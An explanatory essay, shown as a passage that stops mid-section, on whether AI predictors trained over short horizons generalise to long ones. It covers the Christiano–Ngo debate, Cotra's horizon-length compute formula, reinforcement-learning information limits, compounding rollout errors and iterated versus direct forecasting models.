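# Whether a model trained to predict well over short horizons will predict well over much longer ones

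## The question, and what counts as a horizon

Developers train a machine-learning system on examples whose outcomes they can check. Checking is easy when the outcome arrives within seconds or days, as with the next word of a text or the weather six hours from now. But many of the jobs people want these systems to do take months or years, and no developer can wait five years for each of the thousands of examples that training usually requires. Developers can instead train a system over short spans and then use it over long ones. Researchers disagree about how often that works.

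In the comments under Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), Paul Christiano asked whether there is much reason to expect a system that predicts well over 1 minute, 10 minutes and 100 minutes to predict well over 1,000. Both men are researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Ngo thought trial-and-error training would be very difficult on real-world tasks where feedback comes late. His essay asked how anyone would train a system on whether a certain type of extortion leads to an arrest a few months later. He expected developers to teach reasoning skills on tasks with quick feedback and then transfer those skills to tasks with slow feedback. Christiano regarded how well the transfer would go as an open empirical question, and remarked that optimism about it is fairly common in machine learning.

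### Training, policies and generalisation

Nearly all current systems are neural networks, in which information passes through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a network's weights as the strengths of those connections, and training as repeatedly adjusting the weights using examples. For a predictor, each example pairs a present state with a later one. The network predicts the later state, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Any arrangement of weights that keeps the error low satisfies the training objective.

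Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its main training. Developers adjust the weights again using additional data, usually a smaller and more specialised set.

Reinforcement learning does without correct answers. The developer rewards outputs that turn out well and penalises those that turn out badly. When the system acts in some environment, researchers call it an agent, and they call its rule for choosing an action, given what it has observed so far, its policy. Training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward,

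$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step that counts, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Both $T$ and $\gamma$ limit how far ahead the training looks. An action whose benefit arrives after step $T$ adds nothing to $J$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%.

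A system's training horizon is the longest span over which developers scored, rewarded or corrected it. Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in training, and horizon generalisation means performing well over spans longer than the training horizon.

Low training error does not show whether a system has this property. Ngo said on the AXRP podcast (*First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, 2022) that a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but that long time horizons require one that can learn more from less. Christiano's imaginary predictor could hold three unrelated sets of such rules, one for each span it was trained on, or a single model of how the situation changes from one minute to the next. Both versions might score equally well in training, but only the single model has much chance of predicting well at 1,000 minutes.

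### Prediction as a possible exception

Ngo doubted that practice at most tasks over short horizons would teach a system much about doing them over long ones, because doing a task over a much longer time usually means doing a very different task. Whatever reduces reported crime within 10 minutes, or within 100, has very little to do with what reduces it over a year or ten years. A system can add to someone's knowledge over 10 minutes by telling them things, but over a year it might have to do new scientific research. He allowed that prediction was "perhaps" an exception, because it is a very natural concept and carries over in a straightforward way from simulations to reality. He added that much would probably depend on the type of prediction.

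The type should matter because slow influences can make a long forecast badly wrong while barely affecting a short one. If the present state shows everything relevant and the rules of change stay fixed, a forecast over 1,000 minutes only has to apply the same rules more times. But suppose a shop's takings rise by 10% a year as the neighbourhood grows richer. Over 100 minutes the rise is about 0.002%, so a predictor loses almost nothing in training by ignoring it, and the omission hardly matters at 1,000 minutes either. After five years, the forecast is too low by more than a third. A model can learn about slow influences if its training data describe them. For example, a language model trained only to predict the next word may train on history books, where a single page can cover decades.

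Christiano granted that making money over 100 minutes is very different from making it over a year. But he thought the short version almost useless, except in areas like day trading, where the current market price of one's holdings is a good measure of progress. Developers would therefore push towards tasks long enough to be useful. Those tasks already involve preparing for the future, so even longer ones would resemble what the system had practised. He also pointed out that training would by then have covered the roughly six orders of magnitude from one second to one month, leaving little more than one between one month and two years.

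That arithmetic is less reassuring than it looks, because it treats each tenfold stretch as equally hard. Ngo more or less denied this, since the last stretch may be the first to include new competitors, staff turnover and recessions. Much depends on whether tasks stop changing in kind within the longest span that developers can practically train on. The two men also disagreed about how much long-span training data there would be.

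### Christiano's routes to a longer horizon

In the comments on Ngo's essay, Christiano listed several ways in which a model might get from a span of 100 days to one of 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The one closest to his original question is to take a short-term predictor and apply it over more and more steps. Let $f$ be a one-step predictor, a model trained to turn the present state $x_0$ into the next one. Feeding its output back in as its next input gives

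$$\hat{x}_n=\underbrace{f(f(\cdots f}_{n\text{ times}}(x_0)\cdots)),$$

and researchers call the resulting long prediction a rollout. Ten applications of a 100-minute predictor reach 1,000 minutes. This is different from asking the network for a 1,000-minute forecast in one go, which would confront it with a span absent from its training. In a rollout every single call stays within a familiar span. The risk moves to the inputs, because from the second call onwards the model is working from its own guess about the state of the world.

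Another possibility is that the model has learned a step of abstraction that it can repeat. A shopkeeper planning next month, for example, groups sales into days and days into weeks, then plans in weeks rather than customer by customer. If a model has learned to go from seconds to minutes, from minutes to hours, and so on up to weeks, Christiano found it plausible that the same procedure would take it from weeks to months and from months to years. On a logarithmic scale, this is like practising on 1 to 10 and then having to handle 11, 12 and 13. Ngo's objection is strongest here, because the procedure carries over only if a year is built out of months in roughly the way that a month is built out of weeks.

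The length of the horizon matters less for deductive reasoning. An argument about what would be good over 10,000 days can be just as valid as one about 100 days, and Christiano thought that deduction appears to generalise well from a large, messy set of facts to quite different ones. But the premises must still be true at the later date, and deduction alone cannot guarantee that.

Christiano's list also included a route that involves hardly any long-range planning. The system acquires money and other forms of flexible influence today, and tomorrow it follows the policy for a deadline one day closer. Today's action is the same whether the deadline is 100 or 10,000 days away, because money is useful for almost anything. A system could therefore act sensibly towards a distant deadline without a detailed picture of the years in between, and work out the details once the deadline was close enough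 for it to plan that far ahead.

Christiano admitted that most ways of reasoning are hard to write down in a simple list. He expected that many of them would generalise to longer spans and that others would not. Training on growing horizons (3 seconds, then 30 seconds, then 5 minutes) would gradually eliminate the methods that fail to generalise. But this selection acts only on the spans that training reaches, so a method that works up to five minutes and breaks down at an hour will survive a schedule that stops at five minutes. Each additional stage makes it less likely that a surviving method will fail at longer spans, but does not rule it out.

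He mentioned temporal-difference learning in passing too. There a model learns to predict its own judgement a short time later. If $V(x_t)$ is its estimate of how well things will go from state $x_t$ onwards, training pulls that estimate towards

$$r_t+\gamma V(x_{t+1}),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted estimate one step on. Each correction may span only a minute, yet a chain of corrections can carry news of a distant outcome back to the present. The chain needs an anchor, however. Unless real outcomes come in somewhere, the estimates can agree with one another and all be wrong.

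Later in the exchange, Christiano considered a 1-day predictor that a developer wants to use at 10 or 100 days. He expected it to fail at first, but thought that moderate fine-tuning could improve it greatly. This is a weaker claim than horizon generalisation, since fine-tuning on 100-day outcomes makes 100 days the new training horizon. It would still be valuable if true, because long-horizon examples are slow to collect and a developer would need far fewer of them than to train from scratch. Christiano offered this as an expectation, without experimental evidence. He also said that he preferred not to rely on generalisation when designing algorithms, because he did not expect it to work reliably in the way people hope.

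### Four meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use "horizon" for at least four quantities: the lead time of a prediction, the number of steps in a task, the delay before feedback, and how far ahead a system's goals reach. A task can be long by one measure and short by the others. Running a shop involves all four. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and the job of running a shop with two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

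Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the moment it refers to. A forecast of tomorrow's candle sales has a lead time of one day. A forecast of whether the shop will still be trading when its lease runs out has a lead time of up to three years, even though a forecaster may make it in a single step, by answering one question.

A day of reordering stock, changing prices and writing to suppliers may take hundreds of steps, but few of them need a forecast that reaches beyond the week. To isolate this kind of length, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the two founders of Andon Labs, had language-model agents run a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench*. Each sub-task was very simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported a lapse by Luna that looks similar. When Luna dismissed a worker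 who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it had forgotten a policy that it had written. This is only one anecdote, but better forecasting would not have helped, because remembering one's own rule takes no foresight.

Feedback delay is the time between an action and the evidence of whether it was a good one. Signing a lease takes minutes, but it may take years to learn whether it was wise. Ordinary trading also involves feedback delays, though shorter ones. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run vending businesses, contrasts itself with evaluations that end at a completed transaction, because a seller's decisions keep affecting stock and cash long afterwards.

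The feedback delay for a forecast about the future equals the lead time, but for a forecast about the past it can be zero. For example, a developer who has a shop's records from 2015 to 2018 can give a model only the first year's figures, ask how the shop will stand at the end of 2018, and score the answer at once. Most actions can't be scored this way, because old records don't show what would have happened if the shopkeeper had chosen differently. This partly explains why Ngo could treat prediction as a special case. Christiano's 1,000 minutes increase only the lead time, while a year of reducing crime or building wealth also increases the number of steps and the feedback delay.

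How far ahead a system can predict is separate from how far ahead its goals extend. An agent might forecast the shop's sales five years out very accurately and still choose every action to increase this evening's takings. Another might aim to keep the shop open for decades but be unable to predict what will happen next month. Skill at long-range prediction therefore doesn't prove that a system has long-range goals. Christiano and Ngo also disagreed about whether training over short spans tends to produce such goals.

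## What it costs to train on long horizons directly

A developer who doubts that short-horizon skill will carry over could train on long spans from the start. This is expensive for two reasons. First, a long episode, meaning the span of behaviour whose consequences training rewards or penalises, yields few training signals for the computing power it uses. Second, it is hard to tell which actions led to a given signal. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Suppose an agent makes 300 decisions in a month of running a shop, and its only training signal is the month's profit. If the profit is good, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm makes all 300 decisions more likely, including the bad ones. The algorithm can separate good decisions from bad only by averaging over many such months.

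### How little a long episode teaches

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put numbers on the scarcity of signals in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compared reinforcement learning with pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Pre-training corrects the model at every token. Picking out one token from 100,000 or so takes about 16 bits of information, so one correction can teach at most that much. Once a model can guess most of the text, it gains perhaps 3 bits per token. A task that the model simply passes or fails yields, per episode, at most

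$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits},$$

where $p$ is the model's success rate. This comes to 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 99% of the time.

AI companies rarely publish the length of their training episodes, so Ord estimated it at over 10,000 tokens for recent reasoning models. He guessed a million tokens for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Training on those tasks would yield less than a millionth of a bit of information per token, and even less as the tasks got longer.

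Ord called these figures upper limits. A model may absorb less than the text offers, and a developer can get more information from an episode by giving credit for partial success. The bits also differ in value, since learning whether a task succeeded is more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Reinforcement learning had already produced large gains in mathematics and programming when he wrote. He guessed that it teaches a narrow task in great depth but adds little elsewhere. If he is right, training on long episodes in one line of work would not add much long-horizon skill in another.

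Using OpenAI's benchmark data, Ord also found in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers typically had to increase reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold to get the gain that a model gets from using 100 times more compute when answering. Ord links this to reinforcement learning's low information yield, but a low yield only partly explains it. A constant penalty would multiply the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor, which does not explain why each further improvement needs a larger multiple. For that, the yield would have to fall faster over the course of reinforcement learning than over pre-training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on reinforcement-learning scaling.

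### Cotra's formula

Five years before Ord's essay, Ajeya Cotra had made horizon length a central quantity in a forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train a "transformative" AI, roughly one that could speed up economic growth tenfold. She used the human brain as a guide to the size of the model, and calculated

$$\text{training compute}=F\times H\times KP^{\alpha}.$$

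Researchers measure compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. $P$ is the number of parameters, essentially the network's adjustable weights, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of useful training signals a model of that size needs. $F$ is the number of FLOP the model uses per subjective second. CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, describes a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. For a person reading, that is about three or four words.

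The effective horizon length, $H$, is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to get one useful training signal. A signal is useful if it helps show whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. $H$ is larger when feedback is delayed, noisy or rare, because it then takes more experience to tell whether the change helped.

Cotra worked through the case of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. She assumed a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with $P=3\times10^{9}$ and $F=10^{11}$. With her values of $K=1700$ and $\alpha=0.8$, it needs about $6.5\times10^{10}$ signals. Playing a new game well takes a person hours, so she set $H$ at one hour, or 3,600 seconds:

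$$10^{11}\times3600\times1700\times(3\times10^{9})^{0.8}\approx2\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

(Her printed calculation has $10^{11}$ where the parameter count belongs, but her total follows from $3\times10^{9}$.) At her price of $10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, training would cost about $200 million. With everything else the same, it would cost about $65,000 if $H$ were one second and about $2 trillion if $H$ were one year.

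Her median estimate for a transformative model was about $10^{31}$ FLOP if the effective horizon was seconds or minutes, and about $10^{38}$ if it was around a year. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She took the long end seriously because such a model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. That ability seems to have evolved through selection over whole generations, which lasted months or years. A developer might need a comparable amount of experience to tell which of two similar models was the better learner.

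But developers may not need to train on long horizons for everything a model learns. When adults praise children for brushing their teeth, the children learn the habit without waiting decades to see its benefits. Some long-horizon behaviour is also simple enough to learn from few examples. Cotra mentioned OpenAI's system for Dota 2, a video game whose matches last about 20 minutes. The system was trained with a horizon of about two minutes and still beat human players, largely because its fast combat skills made up for mediocre strategy.

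To see how such a mixture might average out, she imagined ten timescales, each ten times longer than the last, running from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years). A fraction $q$ of the training examples goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on, with the remainder at the longest:

$$H=q\sum_{k=0}^{8}(1-q)^k10^k+(1-q)^9\,10^9.$$

With $q=0.8$ the effective horizon is 15 minutes, and with $q=0.2$ it is 4.4 years. Even in the 15-minute case, more than half of the total comes from the billion-second examples, which are only about one in two million examples.

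### A test with handwritten digits

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) uses an artificial game to isolate the extra training needed for credit assignment. At each step, a network receives a random image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and classifies it. The reward is immediate: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The network's answers don't affect later digits.

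The researchers varied how far ahead the training algorithm looked when giving credit. They set the discount factor to

$$\gamma=1-\frac{2}{h+1}$$

for horizon lengths $h$ from 1 to 256. With $h=1$, the discount factor is zero and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. With $h=256$, each answer also gets credit or blame for hundreds of later answers that it did nothing to bring about.

These irrelevant rewards are noise, and the variance of a sum of independent rewards grows in proportion to how many there are. Training works from an estimate of which way to adjust the weights, and Hilton and colleagues derived that the variance of this estimate is approximately

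$$\Sigma+\Pi\left(h+\frac1h-2\right).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the noise inherent in the task and $\Pi$ sets the size of the noise from misplaced credit. Averaging over more samples cancels the extra noise, so the number of samples needed to reach a given performance should be roughly

$$n(h)=a+bh,$$

a fixed cost plus a cost proportional to the horizon.

They then counted the steps that networks of different sizes needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts followed this line closely, but less closely for short horizons and larger networks. At the shortest horizons, the count fell as $h$ rose, which the researchers thought might be due to poorly tuned training settings.

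The fixed term $a$ matters for Cotra's estimates because her formula makes compute strictly proportional to the effective horizon. If $a$ is 100 and $b$ is 1, going from a horizon of 1 to 10 raises the number of samples by only 9%, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it about ninefold. A forecaster who measured compute at a short horizon and scaled it up in proportion to the horizon would therefore overestimate the compute needed at longer ones. Hilton and colleagues described their result as validating and refining Cotra's analysis. Once the horizon is long enough, lengthening it raises the compute for a model of a given size in proportion, without changing the exponent that relates model size to compute. They did not know whether any realistic task has a horizon that long.

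The experiment also leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. The digit game rewards every step and requires no exploration, whereas an agent running a company might never find a successful strategy to learn from. Lengthening the horizon also did not make the game harder, but only made the algorithm take into account rewards that it could safely have ignored. Rare rewards and exploration would require more training still, and the researchers warned that they might also change the exponent. They found that a model needs about 2,000 times more training on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 than a model of the same size needs on the digit game with $h=1$. They suggested that a longer horizon could explain some of that gap, but the two games differ in many other ways.

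### Why the horizon is hard to measure

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by a researcher at Epoch AI, examines the broader hypothesis that a task's horizon length and the model's size together predict the compute needed to learn the task, with the same exponent for every task. Feedback on balancing a pole arrives in under a second, while feedback on running a company can take months or years. Taken at face value, the hypothesis implies that learning to run a company could take up to eight orders of magnitude more compute than learning to balance a pole. The review tentatively concludes that nobody can use the hypothesis in practice to estimate the compute for a transformative model.

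One difficulty is finding the horizon of a real task. A researcher could train many models on the task and fit a curve, but this takes a lot of experiments and careful tuning, and even leading laboratories have published exponents that later work corrected. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) offers some encouragement, since it used small training runs in two games to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute. But predicting the effect of more compute is different from predicting the effect of a longer task. A researcher could instead reason from how long the feedback takes, but this is easy to get wrong. Someone learning to run a company gets much of their useful feedback from customers and staff within days, and nobody knows how to divide the whole job into such feedback loops or how much weight to give each.

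The amount of training required also depends on the method. Christiano's schedule of growing horizons is a curriculum, and Ngo's plan to carry reasoning skills over from tasks with quick feedback is a form of transfer learning. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) adapts the length of episodes to an agent's current competence instead of always allowing the maximum. All these methods aim to avoid using full-length episodes to teach what the system could learn from shorter ones. According to *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, putting the finished task's horizon straight into the formula therefore overestimates the training required.

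How large the overestimate is depends on how many long examples remain necessary. If training uses $D_s$ short examples of length $H_s$ and $D_l$ long examples of length $H_l$, the compute is

$$F\,(H_sD_s+H_lD_l).$$

In Cotra's video-game model, training costs about $88,000 if one-second practice teaches everything except for one signal in 10,000, which takes an hour. If half the signals take an hour, training costs nearly $120 million. The difference depends entirely on how well the short practice transfers, which is what Christiano and Ngo were arguing about. A forecaster who assumes a short effective horizon because developers can train on short tasks is therefore assuming that the short practice transfers well.

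### Ten thousand one-year plans

Christiano and Ngo also disagreed about how much long-horizon data developers could get. Christiano thought it quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, though he put the chance that outcomes over usefully long spans would be far too expensive for training at close to 50%. Ngo accepted that real-world long-horizon data might play a significant role, but he did not expect enough of it to reshape a system's motivations very much. He considered trial and error over a year a weak force because it is so slow, and he thought most human progress came from deliberate design and from trial and error over days or weeks.

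Ten thousand examples would be far too few to train a model from scratch. Cotra's video-game model, which is tiny by the standards of her forecast, needs 65 billion signals. The historical plans could therefore only be used to fine-tune a model that already had most of the skills. Christiano also suggested that developers could train a model to predict the eventual verdict on a plan and use its predictions as feedback. Predicting the verdict often seemed to him much easier than carrying out the plan.

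Training on historical plans takes much less compute. The formula counts the experience that a model processes, and a one-year plan may survive as a 50-page file that a person could read in little more than an hour. Such a file can train a model to judge plans, but because it records what somebody else did, it gives an agent no practice at recovering from its own mistakes seven months into a plan.

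Systems already in use might provide more practice of that kind. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky doubted that developers would reach transformative AI through blind trial and error on long tasks. He expected narrow systems to be useful first, bringing in money and making it easier to collect data on how people interact with AI. That data could cover long projects, but the result of a one-year project would still take a year to arrive.

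## How errors grow when a one-step predictor is run forward

A rollout avoids most of the work of gathering long training examples, because developers can train a one-step predictor on pairs of neighbouring states, which are quick to collect. But every step after the first starts from a slightly wrong state. How fast these errors grow depends partly on the model and partly on the system it predicts.

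### The compounding-error bound

Suppose a system follows a fixed rule $x_{k+1}=F(x_k)$, and the model has learned an approximation $f$ of this rule. A rollout starts from the true current state and repeatedly applies $\hat{x}_{k+1}=f(\hat{x}_k)$. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted and true states after $k$ steps.

The bound depends on two numbers. The first is $\varepsilon$, the largest error the model makes in a single step from a true state. The second is the model's Lipschitz constant, $L$, which *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) defines as the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of inputs. If $L=1.1$, two inputs that are 1 apart produce outputs at most 1.1 apart.

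At each step the model starts from a wrong state, and it would make a small error even from the right one. Adding the two effects gives

$$e_{k+1}=\|f(\hat{x}_k)-F(x_k)\|\le\|f(\hat{x}_k)-f(x_k)\|+\|f(x_k)-F(x_k)\|\le Le_k+\varepsilon.$$

The rollout begins with no error, so $e_1\le\varepsilon$, then $e_2\le\varepsilon(1+L)$, then $e_3\le\varepsilon(1+L+L^2)$. After $K$ steps,

$$e_K\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{K-1}).$$

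The right-hand side equals $\varepsilon K$ when $L=1$ and $\varepsilon(L^K-1)/(L-1)$ otherwise. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof for world models, which are learned simulators that an agent uses to compare possible actions.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound comes to:

| | 10 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L=0.9$ | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
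| $L=1$ | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| $L=1.1$ | 0.16 | 0.98 | about 1,400 |

When $L$ is 0.9, old errors shrink by a tenth at every step, and the total never exceeds 0.1 however long the rollout runs. When $L$ is 1, errors persist and add up. When $L$ is 1.1, they grow by 10% at every step, and by step 100 the error from the first step alone can be 12,500 times its original size.

Reducing the one-step error $\varepsilon$ helps much less when $L>1$. Suppose a forecast is worthless once its error reaches 1. Cutting $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 then extends the usable horizon from 100 steps to 1,000 when $L=1$, but only from 25 steps to 48 when $L=1.1$.

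These figures seem fairly favorable for Christiano's 1,000-minute forecast. Even at $L=1.1$, running a 100-minute predictor for ten steps multiplies the one-step error by at most 16, whereas a one-minute predictor would need 1,000 steps. But more can happen in 100 minutes than in one, so the longer step will usually have a larger $\varepsilon$ and a larger $L$.

Real errors are often much smaller than the bound. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If each step adds an independent random error with a typical size of 0.01, the typical total after 100 steps at $L=1$ is 0.1 rather than 1. At $L=1.1$ it is about 300 rather than 1,400, so cancellation does not keep the error small. $L$ is also a worst case over all states, and a system may amplify differences in a few states and shrink them in all the others. Finally, many quantities have a limited range. A forecast of a party's vote share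 cannot be wrong by 1,400, so a bound of that size is uninformative.

$L$ also depends on the real system. The derivation above passes the old error through the model's rule $f$, but it can equally pass the error through the true rule $F$, as long as $\varepsilon$ also covers the states that the model predicts. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a version for probabilistic models in which the smaller of the two constants applies. A developer could make the model so smooth that its own $L$ falls below 1, but if the real system stretches differences by 1.1, a model that shrinks them cannot follow it closely, and $\varepsilon$ has to rise. Training can reduce the error that the model adds at each step, but it can't change how strongly the real system amplifies a difference.

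### Inputs that the model produced

Developers normally measure $\varepsilon$ on real states, but from the second step onwards a rollout feeds the model its own predictions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how slight mistakes about an object's speed, or about the moment two objects touch, can push a simulated sequence away from anything in the training data, until it shows physically impossible events. The model may do far worse on states unlike its training data than it did in testing.

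A small change to the derivation shows how much this can matter. Let the real system shrink differences, with $L=0.9$, and let the model's one-step error rise by 0.2 for every unit of distance from the true state. Then

$$e_{k+1}\le0.9\,e_k+(\varepsilon+0.2\,e_k)=1.1\,e_k+\varepsilon.$$

The real system would have corrected the early mistakes, but the bound on the rollout's error grows as if the system amplified them. A researcher with a trustworthy simulator could check for this by starting it from one of the model's wrong states. If the simulator drifts back towards the true path while the model keeps moving away, the model is causing the error to grow. More training can fix this, though it can't fix amplification by the real system. Rollout fine-tuning tries to fix it by scoring the model on several steps of its own output.

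Prediction errors do more harm when an agent uses rollouts to choose its actions. Suppose 1,000 plans are all equally poor, and the model rates each of them with some random error. The agent will choose the plan that the model overrates most. The more plans it compares, the larger that overestimate is likely to be. The Shanghai team's roadmap calls this "hallucinating value", a term from earlier work on planning with learned models.

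Unlike a forecaster, an acting agent can observe where it has ended up after each real step and start a new rollout from there, which discards the accumulated error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists this kind of re-anchoring among the useful remedies, along with shorter rollouts, simpler internal representations and explicit estimates of uncertainty, but concludes that none of them eliminates the problem. Re-anchoring also doesn't help someone who must predict today what state a company will be in five years from now, because the observations from the years in between do not exist yet.

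### Chaos, and what remains predictable

Now suppose that the model is perfect, so that $f=F$ and $\varepsilon=0$, but that the measurement of the starting state is off by $e_0$. The bound becomes

$$e_K\le L^Ke_0.$$

In a chaotic system, nearby states separate exponentially on average until they are about as far apart as two states picked at random. One example is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6 again. A starting error of one millionth doubles at every step, so it reaches about a thousandth after 10 steps, and after 20 the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting number 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 10 steps. More training data would not help a model that already has the exact rule.

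This limit applies to predicting the exact path. For almost every starting number, the values produced by the doubling rule spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster can therefore be confident that they will average about 0.5 over a long run, and that about a tenth of them will lie below 0.1, without knowing what the value will be at step 1,000. Similarly, nobody can say which customers will visit a shop on a particular Tuesday three years from now, but its average takings that year may still be predictable. Whether a one-step predictor works at long range depends on whether a developer wants the exact path or long-run statistics.

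A model with a low one-step error can also get the long-run statistics wrong. Suppose a quantity keeps 99% of its value from one step to the next and receives a random shock with a variance of 1 at each step. Over a long run, its variance settles at about 50. A model that estimates the share as 99.9% has a mean squared one-step error only 0.4% above the lowest possible, but when a developer runs it forward with the same random shocks, its variance settles at about 500. A developer who checked only the one-step score would hardly notice the difference between this model and one with the correct share. Comparing long rollouts with real data would reveal it, but only if some of the real records are long.

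### Iterating one model, or training one for each lead time

A developer could avoid feeding a model's predictions back into it by training a separate model for each lead time. One would predict the next step, another the state 10 steps ahead, and another the state 100 steps ahead. Each of these direct models starts from a real observation, so errors in earlier predictions don't carry over into later ones.

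Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Least-Squares Multi-Step Koopman Operator for Model Predictive Control*, analyse iterated and direct prediction for controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. They show that the error of the iterated model can grow exponentially with the horizon. Their error bound for the direct model depends only on the mapping it has to learn, from the present state to the later one.

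That mapping may, however, become very hard to learn. Under the doubling rule, a graph of the value 20 steps ahead against the starting value is a sawtooth with about a million teeth, so direct prediction does not avoid the difficulty caused by chaos. It also needs training examples that span the whole lead time, which means a direct 100-step model has a training horizon of 100 steps. Of the two methods, only iteration can predict further ahead than the model's training horizon.

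When a developer does have the longer examples, which kind of model predicts better depends on whether the model observes everything relevant, as Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*. They study linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and any control inputs, plus random noise. They compare a one-step model that they iterate, a direct model with separate weights for every lead time, and, as a compromise, a one-step model trained to minimise its error over several steps.

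When the observations include the full state and there are enough of them, the iterated one-step model has the lowest prediction error, followed by the compromise and then the direct model. For all three, the excess error over the best possible forecast shrinks at a rate of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of observations, but its size differs between them by a constant factor.

The iterated model does well because its training targets, one step ahead, contain the random noise of only that step, while targets 10 steps ahead contain the accumulated noise of all 10. The direct model also has to learn each lead time separately, without using the fact that a single rule produces them all.

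The formulas of Somalwar and colleagues make this easy to see for a single quantity that follows $x_{t+1}=ax_t+\text{noise}$. At a lead time of $H$ steps, the avoidable part of the mean squared error works out as approximately

$$\frac{H^2a^{2(H-1)}}{N}\ \text{(iterated)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1N\sum_{m=0}^{H-1}(2m+1)\,a^{2m}\ \text{(direct)},$$

in units of the noise variance. Ten steps ahead, leaving out the shared factor of $1/N$, this gives:

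| | Iterated | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| $a=0.5$ | 0.0004 | 2.2 |
| $a=0.9$ | 15 | 31 |
| $a$ close to 1 | 100 | 100 |

The iterated model's advantage is very large when disturbances die away quickly and disappears as $a$ approaches 1. In systems with several variables, some of the advantage can remain even then. The analysis covers only stable systems, in which disturbances eventually fade, so it does not show that iteration is better when the system amplifies errors.

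The ranking reverses when part of the state is hidden. For example, a single photograph of a moving ball shows its position but not its speed. A one-step model learns the average next position of a ball in that place. Iterating the model applies this average at every step, even though the real ball keeps its own speed. A direct model isn't given the speed either, but it learns the correct average outcome at each lead time. Somalwar and colleagues prove that the direct model's remaining error, which more data does not remove, is at most that of the compromise, and that the compromise's is at most that of the iterated model.

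In one example, the influence of the present state eventually fades by about 10% per step. The one-step model is fitted to noisy measurements of only one of the system's two variables, so it learns that this influence fades by 1% per step. Its long forecasts therefore depend on today's reading long after that reading has stopped being useful.

The same two rankings held in a simulated nonlinear system at horizons of 5 to 25 steps. The models were also used to control simulated systems. In one case with a hidden variable, only the direct model produced a controller that kept the system stable. When the full state was visible, the compromise predicted better than the direct model but controlled the system worse, so a better forecast does not always lead to better decisions.

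All of these models predict from the latest observation alone. Two photographs of the ball would reveal its speed, and a model given a longer history can often infer what a single observation leaves out. The result is therefore a warning about iterating a model whose inputs omit something important. Inputs probably usually do so for the questions that Christiano and Ngo discussed, because no dataset records everything that will affect a company or a crime rate. These hidden influences give a developer a reason to prefer a direct model, but there may be too few long examples to train one well.

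### Copying an expert over many steps

A similar problem arises in behaviour cloning, where developers record an expert at work and train a model to choose the same action in each recorded state. Suppose the model drives a car and chooses wrongly in 1% of the states that the expert visits. After a mistake, the car may drift towards the edge of the road, where the expert never drove, so the recordings contain no example of how to steer back.

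In the worst case, one mistake spoils every later step. If the chance of a mistake is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the chance that the model has made one by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon t$. Over $H$ steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is then at most

$$\varepsilon(1+2+\dots+H)=\frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

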